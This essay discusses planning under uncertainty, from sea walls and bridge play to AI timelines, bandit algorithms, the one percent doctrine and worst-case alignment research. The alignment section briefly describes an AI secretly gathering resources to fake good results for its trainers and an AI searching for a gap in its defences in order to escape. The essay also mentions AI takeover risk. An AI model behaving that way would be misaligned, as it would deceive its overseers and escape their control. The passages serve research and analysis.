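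Suppose the town can't settle it, and its best guess is 5 percent. If it maximises expected value on that guess, it will build ordinary medium defences, which save an average of £2 million if the guess is right but lose an average of £13 million if the true chance is 30 percent. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the main worry behind robust decision making is that the best plan for one estimate may do very badly under others that the evidence has not ruled out.

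A defender of expected value can reply that the town should include its doubts in its probability. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that the 30 percent figure is right, and otherwise trusts the 5 percent figure, its overall probability of a large rise is 10 percent. That is enough for both approaches to favour the flexible wall. They differ when the town has no defensible way to say how much it trusts each estimate. Calculating expected value then requires a number that the evidence doesn't support, while robust satisficing requires a threshold and a way of comparing the range of estimates under which each plan is acceptable.

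Experience does not yet show which approach works better for long-term plans. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust decision making is too new for anyone to have seen its long-run results. Dewar and colleagues thought that even watching one plan for many years would prove little about assumption-based planning unless planners could compare it with a rival plan running at the same time, which a town can't do when it builds only one wall.

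## Should you plan for the futures in which your actions matter most?

A robust strategy does acceptably well in many futures, including some where the planner's choice makes little difference. Planners could instead concentrate on the futures where their choice matters most, even if those futures are unlikely. The bridge declarer did this by assuming East held the missing ace.

### When you can plan as if something were true

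Let A be an assumption, such as "East has the ace". The expected value of an action *a* has two parts, one for the case in which A is true and one for the case in which it is false:

EV(a) = P(A) × U(a | A) + P(not A) × U(a | not A)

P(A) is the planner's credence in A, and U(a | A) is how well action a turns out, on average, if A is true. Suppose the second part of the total, which covers the case where A is false, is the same for every available action. It adds the same amount to every total, so it can't affect which is largest. P(A) can't change the order either, as long as it is above zero, because it multiplies U(a | A) by the same number for every action. So the action that is best if A is true is best overall, and the planner can reason as if A were certain.

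The equal-outcome condition is that if assumption A is false, all the available actions do equally well or badly. A doesn't have to be likely. Some people use the same reasoning to argue that you may plan on success when failure is otherwise certain.

The derivation also assumes that P(A) is the same whatever the planner does. That is true of cards the opponents already hold, but not of many other things. Suppose a campaign group thinks there is a 20 percent chance that governments will sign a fishing treaty. The treaty would protect 10 species if the group pays for monitoring and 6 if it doesn't. Without a treaty, nothing the group does will protect any species. A group that assumes a treaty will spend its money on monitoring, which protects an average of 2 species. But if spending the money on lobbying would raise the chance of a treaty to 50 percent, lobbying would protect an average of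 3.

The equal-outcome condition can also fail by a small margin that turns out to matter. Suppose a disease is destroying a crop, there is a 10 percent chance that a fungus causes it, and the government can afford only one remedy:

| | A fungus causes it (10%) | Something else causes it (90%) | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a fungicide | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Breed resistant plants | 10% | 8% | 8.2% |

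If the government assumes a fungus, the fungicide looks five times as good as breeding, but overall it is clearly worse. Its lead of 40 percentage points applies only in the 10 percent of cases with a fungus. The other cases are nine times as likely, so breeding needs a lead of only 40 ÷ 9, or about 4.4 points, in those cases to cancel it. The fungicide would be better overall only if breeding's success rate without a fungus were below about 4.4 percent.

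If the chance of a fungus were 1 percent, a 0.4-point lead for the alternative when there is no fungus would cancel the fungicide's advantage. So the less likely an assumption is, the closer the options' outcomes must be when it is false for planning around it to make sense.

Bridge meets the condition only roughly, since a declarer who wrongly assumes that East has the ace may fail by two tricks instead of one. If a successful contract scores 420 points and each missing trick loses 50, playing on the assumption gains 470 points over failing by one trick when it is right and loses 50 more when it is wrong. It is therefore the better play when East has at least about a 10 percent chance of holding the ace.

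### The case for planning on early AI

Leverage is how much difference a planner's efforts would make if a given future came about. When the equal-outcome condition holds, the planner has leverage only if A is true. More often, planners have some leverage in every future, and they should weight each future by its probability multiplied by their leverage in it. A future that is half as likely as another deserves as much attention if the same effort does twice as much good there.

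People who work on the risks of AI often apply this idea to AI timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many of them argue for planning as if it will arrive within a few years, for three main reasons:

- Few people are preparing for it now, so each extra person adds more. If it arrives later, governments and charities will have had longer to prepare.
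- The risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is probably higher if AI arrives soon. That leaves more risk for each person to reduce.
- The world will have changed less, so it is easier to work out which companies, laws and technical methods will matter.

None of these reasons requires early arrival to be the most likely outcome. But they do not meet the equal-outcome condition, because people can also do useful work for a world in which AI arrives late.

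### Forethought's estimates

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, compares three scenarios in which AI does all the work of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The note separates two ways of improving the long-term future. People can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, or improve the future that follows if there isn't one, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

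The value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future would be without one, and the value of improving that future depends on how likely we are to avoid a takeover. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of avoiding a takeover, and the future without one would be worth 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The expected value is 0.7 × 40 = 28. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.4, and raising the value of the future by one point adds 0.7. If the future were worth 60 instead, each percentage point would add 0.6, or 50 percent more.

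For this reason, the researchers estimated how good the future would be on each timeline if people avoided a takeover. They multiplied four probabilities: avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to enough people with good values, and then avoiding serious mistakes in how people develop and combine their values. They estimated that the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 55 to 90 percent more valuable than on the 2045 one. The main problem with the 2027 timeline was the risk that a very small group would seize power in a sudden transition, while on the 2045 timeline it was that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence.

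Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this, and should concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives early.

Forethought suggests that funders working on takeover risk should instead focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives by 2027, there will be little time to hire and train people, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. By 2035, funders could have built new organisations, and might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively suggests about 2045, since society is more likely to have avoided a takeover if AI arrives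 later.

The researchers call the estimates a back-of-the-envelope calculation, think its assumptions are too strong, and describe several of the inputs as "illegible guesses". They say they could easily have found the 2027 future most valuable on a different day. They consider the general method more important than the numbers.

Their caution is justified. On a scale where 1 means a nearly ideal future is certain, the two researchers' estimates for 2035 are 0.27 and 0.068, a fourfold difference. One of them puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10 percent on the short timeline and 50 percent on the long one. That guess about the politics of the 2040s accounts for about nine tenths of the risk of extreme power concentration in the same researcher's figures for 2045. The arithmetic also seems to be wrong, since the published probabilities for that scenario multiply to about 0.16,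 not 0.14. Correcting this would reduce the "90 percent" to about 75.

Forethought deliberately left out how likely each date is, so you can't decide what to work on from its figures alone. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points on the 2027 timeline or one on the 2035 timeline, and the 2035 future is worth 40 percent more. Work on the 2027 timeline then has more leverage, by 2 to 1.4. But if 2035 is twice as likely, work on the 2035 timeline has the higher expected value, by 2.8 to 2.

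### Planning with broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that informed people disagree too much about when transformative AI will arrive for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. His own median was 2038, and he gave an 80 percent chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years after publication.

Even forecasters who expect AI early may give a wide range of dates. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied a 28 percent chance that AI would match top human experts during the current US presidential term, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after, and 24 percent for some later date. A planner who treated the most likely term as certain would repeat the mistake of the town that built low defences because a small rise was most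 likely.

Ord warns that uncertainty does not entitle people to plan on whichever credible date they like. He compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider "no eruption" credible. The mayor's assumption is probably true, but it fails the equal-outcome condition badly. If the volcano erupts, whether the town has prepared will matter far more than the cost of preparing. Sorting futures into plausible and implausible would not stop the mayor, because "no eruption" is plausible.

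Ord therefore wants governments to prepare more for early AI. But he thinks that people who already specialise in AI risk may focus on it too much and undervalue work that takes five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to go from first plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have if it were certain to have enough time.

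Suppose the book would achieve 10 units of good if AI comes late and none if it comes early, while briefing ministers would achieve 4 if AI comes late and 6 if it comes early. A planner who assumes AI will come early would choose the briefings. But with an 80% chance that AI comes late, the book has an expected value of 8 and the briefings 4.4. As with the crop disease, planning on the less likely case leads to the worse choice.

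Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, then even after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first, it will still be their best option about half the time. His examples include his book *The Precipice* and Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members. These projects succeeded, so they probably give too favorable a picture of what the average five-year project achieves.

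In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord's solution is a portfolio in which the whole community covers every plausible period while individuals specialise. Someone well placed to achieve something this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

A portfolio makes sense because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than those who join later. Suppose AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving early and a 40 percent chance of arriving late, and a community has 20 researchers who each prepare for one of these dates. The first 10 to prepare for a date achieve 10 units each if AI arrives then, and any others achieve 2 each. Preparing for the wrong date achieves nothing. If all 20 prepare for early AI, the expected total is 0.6 × 120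 = 72 units. If they divide equally, it is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100 units.

If others in the field are preparing for AI to arrive later, a researcher has a good reason to plan as if it will arrive early, even without believing that it will. The same assumption would be reckless for a government minister who is responsible for preparing for both possibilities.

### Does work for early AI help if AI comes late?

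The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He accepts that the range of possible dates is wide, but gives early arrival more weight than Ord does. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. He also thinks people reason more realistically about the near future. He expects work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late AI tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

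That last claim is about the second part of the expected-value formula, and it can matter more than the date. Suppose three projects would achieve the following:

| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Project for late AI | 2 | 6 |
| Project for early AI that stays useful | 10 | 5 |
| Project for early AI that becomes obsolete | 10 | 1 |

The early-AI project that stays useful beats the late-AI project whenever the chance of early AI is above 11 percent. The early-AI project that becomes obsolete does so only above about 38 percent. Both therefore beat the late-AI project at Greenblatt's 50 percent, but only the one that stays useful does at Ord's 20 percent. Greenblatt and Ord were forecasting slightly different events, but their estimates are far enough apart for the comparison to hold. So they could agree about many projects while disagreeing about timelines.

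Greenblatt's claim is a personal judgement, and it probably holds better for some projects than for others. Training a technical researcher to deal with today's AI systems should help later too, because the researcher can move to new problems. Forethought's examples of work that is harder to postpone include reaching school pupils, supporting politicians early in their careers, and developing a community of AI safety researchers in China. All of these take years, so a group that waits until it is sure that AI will come late will have lost that time.

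Some plans for early AI could also do harm if AI comes late. People who loudly predict a date may lose their audience when that date passes, and Ord fears this will happen after 2027. Greenblatt agrees that people who focus on early AI should consider such downsides, but thinks they are usually small. He is most sympathetic to the objection that work on improving the future in other ways may have more leverage if AI comes late, a view Forethought tentatively shares.

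### When the forecast changes

Forecast AI timelines have become much shorter since Ord's essay. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

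Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

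Other writers disagree about how far to move. Ord still gave 2038 as his median in the interview, but he recorded it in July, before METR's estimate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real-world tasks than the influential forecasts predict, and that the gap is growing. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not published the same detail, so Naam's figures do not directly contradict METR's.

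If the November forecasters are right, early AI is likely enough to justify many projects that would become obsolete if AI came late. A funder can respond to such a forecast by moving money within months. Someone halfway through training for a new career can't change direction as easily, which is another reason for a community to divide the work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. This standard is demanding for any single project, since a ten-year project will always fail the first part, but it is more reasonable for a government or a whole community.

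The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though the forecasters want companies to pause or slow development. A planner who treats 2027 as fixed could overlook that option, as the campaign group overlooked lobbying when it assumed a treaty. A company could make the opposite mistake and bring the date forward by building advanced AI quickly because it thinks somebody else soon will.

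### Assuming a world like today's

In 2022, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky proposed a different kind of useful assumption, which he called "nearcasting". Nearcasting means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. He adapted the name from "nowcasting", which includes estimating who would win an election if it took place today.

Karnofsky's main example was an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They train their systems largely by having people approve or reject what the systems do. They can also delay by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor releasing something similar but less safe. With these details, a planner can ask what Magma should test during the delay and what would justify releasing the system. Those questions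 are much easier to answer usefully than "What should the world do about AI at some point in the next 30 years?"

Karnofsky's case for nearcasting was partly about leverage, because a world like today's is more likely if AI arrives soon, when people would have little time to react. But nearcasting doesn't depend on the equal-outcome condition. Its main purpose is to make the problem simple enough to think about, much as a physicist might first work out how a ball falls in a vacuum and then allow for the air. Karnofsky likewise planned to ask afterwards how the advice should change if AI took longer or came from different methods. Government planners write detailed scenarios for similar reasons.

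The second step is essential because the assumption can be badly wrong. Karnofsky himself thought reality would probably differ from the Magma scenario, in which the world changes little until transformative AI is almost ready and then changes very suddenly. Ord lists many things that could change by 2035, including the leading AI companies, the main technical methods, China's ability to make advanced chips, and public opinion after years of job losses. Advice to test a powerful system before releasing it should still apply after most of these changes, but advice to build a close relationship with today's leading company might apply after none of them.

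Karnofsky also suggested repeating the exercise as the world changes, to see which conclusions last. The Magma scenario already needs revision because its systems learned mainly from human approval. According to Wiblin's summary, recent leaps in mathematics and coding came from training systems through repeated attempts at problems whose answers can be checked. A planner repeating the exercise now would have to ask what Magma should do about skills that are harder to check.

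## When does it pay to lean towards optimism or pessimism?

A planner who assumes one particular future, as Karnofsky does in assuming a world much like today's, has to argue for that future. A planner can also adopt a rule that pushes every estimate in the same direction. For example, they might assume that anything they have hardly tried will turn out well, or that their model is wrong in whatever way would hurt them most. Under either rule, the planner knowingly acts on numbers that differ from their forecast.

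### Optimism when you can try again

Suppose a town has two versions of a letter inviting residents to sign up for flood warnings. It sent letter A to 100 households, and 60 signed up. It sent letter B to only 4, and 2 signed up. Letter A looks better, but 4 households are too few to judge letter B.

Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between finding the best machine and playing the one that looks best so far. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied a simple rule called UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". After trying every option once, the gambler always chooses the option with the highest score:

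score = average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here *t* is the total number of trials, *n* is the number of trials of that option, and ln is the natural logarithm. After the town's 104 letters, the scores are:

A: 0.6 + √(2 × 4.64 / 100) ≈ 0.90

B: 0.5 + √(2 × 4.64 / 4) ≈ 2.02

So the town sends letter B next. A score of 2.02 makes no sense as a forecast, because a household can't sign up more than once. But the town uses the score only to choose the next letter, and it works well for that.

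The bonus for letter B shrinks as the town learns more. If half the households sent letter B continue to sign up, the town will send it 54 more times and then go back to letter A. If the true rates are 60 percent for letter A and 50 percent for letter B, the town loses about five sign-ups this way. If letter B's true rate is 80 percent, the town will discover that and gain from every later letter. A pessimistic town might have dropped letter B after four tries and never found out. Optimism has the advantage here because a town that overestimates a letter keeps testing it and can correct the mistake, which it can't do if a low estimate leads it to stop testing.

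Auer and colleagues proved a limit on how much the rule can cost. In this problem, regret means the total expected loss from not choosing the best option every time. After N trials, it is at most:

8 × Σ (ln N / Δ) + (1 + π²/3) × Σ Δ

Δ is the gap between an option's true average and the best option's, and the sums cover every worse option. The proof starts from the fact that the rule can choose a worse option only if the best option has had very bad luck, the worse option has had very good luck, or the worse option has had too few trials. Such luck soon becomes extremely rare, and about 8 ln N / Δ² trials of the worse option are enough to rule out the third case. Each of those trials yields, on average, Δ less than the best option would, which gives the first part of the formula.

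If two letters' true rates differ by 10 percentage points, the limit on lost sign-ups after a million letters is about 1,106, compared with 100,000 for a town that always sent the worse letter. Lai and Robbins had already shown that regret must grow at least in proportion to ln N, so no rule can do much better in the long run. The rule may also do well over 1,000 letters, but the guarantee doesn't show that it will, because the limit is then about 553 and the town could not lose more than 100 by any method.

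The guarantee also holds only if the town sees the result of each letter and each letter's true success rate stays the same. The results must lie between 0 and 1, so that no single mistake can be ruinous. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) that nearly all earlier solutions relied on statistical assumptions about the slot machines, and they study what a gambler can do without such assumptions.

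It is possible to keep learning without optimism. In experiments by Auer and colleagues, a rule that usually chose the option with the best record, and sometimes chose at random, almost always did best when carefully tuned but did much worse when badly tuned. The benefit seems to come from continuing to try different options, and optimism is a convenient way to ensure that.

A sea wall meets almost none of these conditions. The town builds one only once a century, the sea may behave differently by the end of that century, and a flood that shows the wall is too low may drown people. Optimism about untested options makes more sense for the parts of a flood plan that the town can test cheaply, such as warning letters or a new kind of barrier on one street, with pumps ready in case it fails.

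### Hope as a benefit in itself

People enjoy looking forward to good things, even things that never happen. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) asked what someone should believe if this pleasure counts as part of a good life. In their model, optimistic beliefs make people happier now but lead them to make worse decisions. The best beliefs give the highest average happiness over a whole life.

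These beliefs are usually somewhat too optimistic, because a small bias brings noticeable pleasure and does very little harm. For example, someone who ought to save £200 a month loses almost nothing by saving £195. Suppose each percentage point of over-optimism adds 1 unit of pleasure, while a bias of *b* points leads to worse decisions that take away 0.05 × b² units. A bias of one point then adds 1 unit and takes away 0.05. The best bias is ten points, which adds 10 units and takes away 5. At 20 points the gain and the loss are both 20 units, so the person would be just as well off with accurate beliefs.

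The model could explain some familiar behaviour. People with these beliefs save too little when young, and they may buy lottery tickets so they can dream of winning, even though the tickets lose money on average. Their beliefs become more accurate when mistakes would do more harm.

This result gives a public planner no reason to be optimistic. Brunnermeier and Parker state that, in their main model, enjoying hope is the only reason to distort beliefs, and that any resulting change in behavior makes people worse off. In the climber's case, by contrast, confidence improved the jump, and the economist Albert Hirschman suggested that underestimating difficulties gets worthwhile projects started.

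A council that plans around a low estimate of sea-level rise builds a lower wall, whether it believes the estimate or merely accepts it. Believing it also gives the councillors the pleasure of hope, but the residents would suffer any flood that resulted.

Residents enjoy hope too, and 10,000 people sleeping better is a real benefit, but it doesn't require a lower wall. In the model, the same beliefs control a person's feelings and choices, so the person can't have the pleasure without the worse decisions. A town, however, can give its engineers honest figures whatever its residents feel. And if it kept residents cheerful by misleading them, some would buy houses in places that flood.

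### Pessimism about the model itself

Robust control began in engineering as a way to design systems that still work when the designer's model of them is somewhat wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to planners who have several models and suspect that none is correct, such as a government using competing climate models to set climate policy.

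Their criterion works as if the planner had an opponent:

1. The planner lists the models they take seriously. Each gives a probability for every state.
2. For each action, the opponent chooses whatever probabilities would make the expected result worst.
3. The opponent pays a penalty for choosing probabilities far from all the planner's models, so far-fetched fears count for less.
4. The planner chooses the action that does best against this opponent.

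In the most convenient version, the value of an action *a* is:

V(a) = min(p) [ Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s) + λ × min(q ∈ Q) R(p, q) ]

Q is the list of models, *q* is one of them, and *p* is the opponent's choice of probabilities. R(p, q) is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far *p* is from *q*. It is zero only when the two are the same. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the town takes only one model seriously, with the same probabilities as before (0.5 for a small rise in sea level, 0.4 for a moderate one and 0.1 for a large one). The table shows the loss, in £ million, that the criterion assigns to each of the original three kinds of defence. The last column shows the probability that the opponent would give to a large rise if the town chose medium defences.

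| Penalty (λ) | Low | Medium | High | Chance of a large rise used against medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 54 | 40 | 60 | 10% |
| 100 | 78 | 46 | 60 | 23% |
| 50 | 109 | 55 | 60 | 45% |
| 30 | 142 | 69 | 60 | 76% |
| Almost zero | 210 | 130 | 60 | Almost 100% |

When the penalty is infinite, the opponent has to use one of the planner's own models. A planner with only one model then maximises expected value, while a planner with several judges each action by the model that makes it look worst. The traveller with two traffic services would therefore judge leaving late by the 20 percent figure and get up early. As the penalty falls, the opponent can move further from the models, and the planner becomes more cautious. When the penalty is almost zero, only the worst outcome matters. In this example, the town switches from medium to high defences when λ falls below about 40.

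Unlike the minimax-regret rule, this kind of pessimism takes account of how unlikely a disaster is. Minimax regret favoured high defences even when the chance of a large rise was one in a thousand. At that probability, with λ at 30, medium defences would have a loss of about £31 million under the robust criterion, and the town would build those.

The town still has to choose λ, and choosing 30 rather than 50 would change which wall it builds. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat λ as a measure of how much the planner fears that the models are wrong, and sea-level data can't settle how fearful a town should be. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) also warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that planners who allow for too many kinds of error may have little useful to say about the decision.

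The protection also doesn't cover any state that every model on the list gives a probability of zero. The penalty for including such a state is infinite, so the opponent can never use it, however small λ is. For example, a town whose models all leave out the river will be no better prepared for floodwater trapped behind its sea defences.

### Treating one percent as certainty

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that Pakistani scientists might help al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. The London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* recounts that a Libyan informant had told the CIA that a Pakistani group had offered Libya similar help. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". This became known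 as the one percent doctrine, after the title of Suskind's 2006 book.

In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind explains that Cheney wanted a different way to think about "a low probability, high impact event". Cheney's worry was reasonable, because a government that waited until a nuclear attack was more likely than not would wait far too long, and intelligence officers may be unable to tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent one.

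But a small chance of a disaster does not justify the same response as a certain disaster. Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of harm and a response would be sure to prevent it. The response is justified if it does up to 1,000 units of harm itself when the attack is certain, but only up to 10 when the chance of attack is 1 percent. Questioning the scientists might do 5 units of harm, so it is justified in either case. A war that does 500 units of harm would be justified if the attack were certain, but at 1 percent it does fifty times as much harm as it can be expected to prevent.

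The equal-outcome condition doesn't hold here, because a war is far worse than doing nothing if the suspicion is false, as it would be 99 times in 100.

The rule can also contradict itself. If invading a country had a 1 percent chance of causing a nuclear attack elsewhere, the government would have to treat that attack as certain too, so the rule would both require and forbid the invasion.

No government could apply such a rule consistently. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening and that the Bush administration did not act on every such threat. It argues that the doctrine really served to justify ignoring unwelcome analysis. If a hundred threats pass the test and the government can respond to only five, it has to choose among them. Evidence about which threats are more likely would help it choose, but the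 doctrine plays down that evidence.

The Carnegie Endowment (2006) criticised the doctrine during the Iraq war as a departure from accepted norms. The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of suspected weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. The doctrine's role in the invasion is hard to judge, because officials had publicly said they were confident the weapons existed. But the war shows how damaging a response to a false suspicion can be.

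### Worst cases in alignment research

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people want, also plan around failures they consider far from certain. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, describes looking for plausible stories about how a proposed training method could fail. If he finds one, he concludes that the method can't handle the worst plausible case and looks for another that can.

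In one of Christiano's stories, people train an AI by approving plans whose results look good to them. The AI then finds a plan to secretly gather resources and use them to create a convincing fiction, because this looks better than anything it could really achieve. Christiano thinks this kind of failure is likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He rejects training by human feedback alone as a full solution because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

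Like Cheney, Christiano sets a low bar for taking a danger seriously. But when Christiano is wrong about a danger, he has usually just done some extra research, and he can return to the rejected method later, whereas a government can't undo an invasion. A method that works in the worst case should also work in easier ones, which is not true of a war.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that people assume the worst for several reasons, which they often confuse. One reason is that something may be working against you. Suppose researchers close nine of the ten gaps in a system's defences. An AI trying to escape will look for the tenth, so they have gained little. But the process that trains the AI is not aimed at producing a dangerous one. If one in ten of the systems it might produce is dangerous, the chance of getting a dangerous one is about 10 percent, and reducing that to 1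 percent is real progress. Shlegeris admits that he has confused these two cases himself.

Another reason is to make a problem simpler and its solution more general. People who design secret codes assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know that usually nobody is listening, but a code that is secure under this assumption will work whether or not anyone is.

Researchers may also focus on bad cases because their work can make more difference there, but the same reasoning can favour optimism. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of avoiding disaster follows an S-shaped curve as researchers make progress. On the curve he uses, a little extra progress reduces the chance of disaster about 25 times as much when that chance is 50 percent as when it is 1 or 99 percent. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on situations that are worse than they expect, while someone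 who thinks it nearly certain should work on situations that are better. Both still need to consider how likely those situations are.

Some problems have no solution in the worst case, and researchers who plan only for that case may reject methods that would usually have worked. Suppose one method would prevent disaster in 70 percent of the plausible situations, and researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding a perfect method in time. Their chance of preventing disaster is 10 percent if they work only on the perfect method, 70 percent if they work only on the imperfect one, and 73 percent if they can do both. The search for a perfect method is worth some effort, but most of the protection comes from the imperfect method, which a strict worst-case test would reject.

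## How does assuming success distort a plan?

A strict worst-case test can make researchers reject a method that would usually work. People can also make the opposite mistake and stay with a method that will probably fail, because they think nothing else could succeed. They argue roughly like this:

1. My scheme will work only if a certain assumption is true.
2. If the assumption is false, we will fail whatever we do.
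3. So my choice matters only if the assumption is true.
4. If it is true, the best choice is to pursue my scheme.
5. So I should plan as if it were true.

Suppose a ship is sinking, and its only lifeboat has an old patch with a 10 percent chance of holding. If everyone who stays on board will drown, the crew should launch the boat and plan the voyage as if the patch will hold. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because they satisfy the equal-outcome condition that every option ends in failure if the patch doesn't hold.

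But the second premise is easy to accept too soon. If there is a 15 percent chance that another ship will reach the wreck in time, and that ship would never find a small boat, the crew should stay on board.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, criticised this reasoning in an essay in April 2022. He thought advanced AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that nobody had a plan with a real chance of preventing it. Even so, he did not think people should defend a doubtful plan by saying everyone was doomed without it.

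Yudkowsky accepts that people may get lucky, but he thinks they are unlikely to get the particular luck that a given scheme needs. Suppose a scheme's assumption has a 2 percent chance of being true, and there are 20 other possible strokes of luck that nobody has thought of, each with an independent 1 percent chance. The chance of at least one of the 20 happening is about 18 percent. People can use such luck only if they still have money, colleagues who trust them and an accurate idea of their situation. A group that has used up all of these on its own scheme is ready only for the case where its assumption is true. The objection is weaker against a scheme that uses few resources and that its supporters can drop as soon as something better appears.

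People also tend to make such assumptions more than once. Each time they meet an unpleasant possibility, they can say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Suppose a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 30 percent chance of being true. The chance that the first two both hold is 9 percent, and the chance that all five hold is 0.24 percent, or about 1 in 400, even though the fifth assumption looks no worse than the first. Yudkowsky complains that people who plan this way usually don't count their assumptions. He thinks a person could use the argument only once, if it worked at all.

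A limit of one assumption is logically too strict. A bridge declarer who needs two cards to be in the right places can sensibly assume that both are. If the five assumptions tend to be true together, the chance that they all hold could be much higher than 0.24 percent. But the planner still needs to know that chance to compare the plan with alternatives. If it is 0.24 percent, an alternative with a 1 percent chance of success is about four times as likely to succeed, even if the plan is sure to work when all five assumptions hold.

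Yudkowsky also thinks first impressions are far too favourable in difficult fields such as rocketry and computer security. If an alignment scheme looked certain to work in theory, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50 percent chance in practice. If it seemed to have a 40 percent chance, he would give it zero. He offers no data for these adjustments, and zero can't be literally right. But some adjustment makes sense for a design with many parts that all have to work. If a new secret code has ten parts and its designer has a 30 percent chance of getting each one wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 2.8 percent.

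Desperate schemes can also do harm, especially if their supporters answer every criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. Suppose humanity has a 5 percent chance of surviving, and a reckless scheme has a 1 percent chance of saving everyone. If the scheme fails, it will have angered governments and wasted talented people's time, reducing the chance that other efforts succeed from 5 percent to 3 percent. Trying the scheme would therefore lower the overall chance of survival to 1 + 0.99 × 3, or just under 4 percent, so it would be better not to try it. Yudkowsky similarly rejects raising money by exaggerating how much hope there is, because people who have been misled will be harder to work with if a real opportunity appears.

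### Nine failed predictions

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, saw people slip into this kind of reasoning during an exercise he described in July 2024 in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*. The exercise used *Baba Is You*, a computer game in which players solve puzzles partly by pushing words around to change the rules. Players normally learn by trying things out, but Arnold asked people to write a complete plan before they moved, give a probability for each step, and try to solve the level on the first attempt.

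Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise separately. Two were new to the game and got through the easy opening levels, while the third had played before. Each then faced a harder level that looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. They said they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely, but gave it about a 70 percent chance. When the plan failed, they chose another doubtful assumption and again gave it about 70 percent. Only one researcher lowered the figure, to 60 percent. Each made three predictions, and all nine were wrong.

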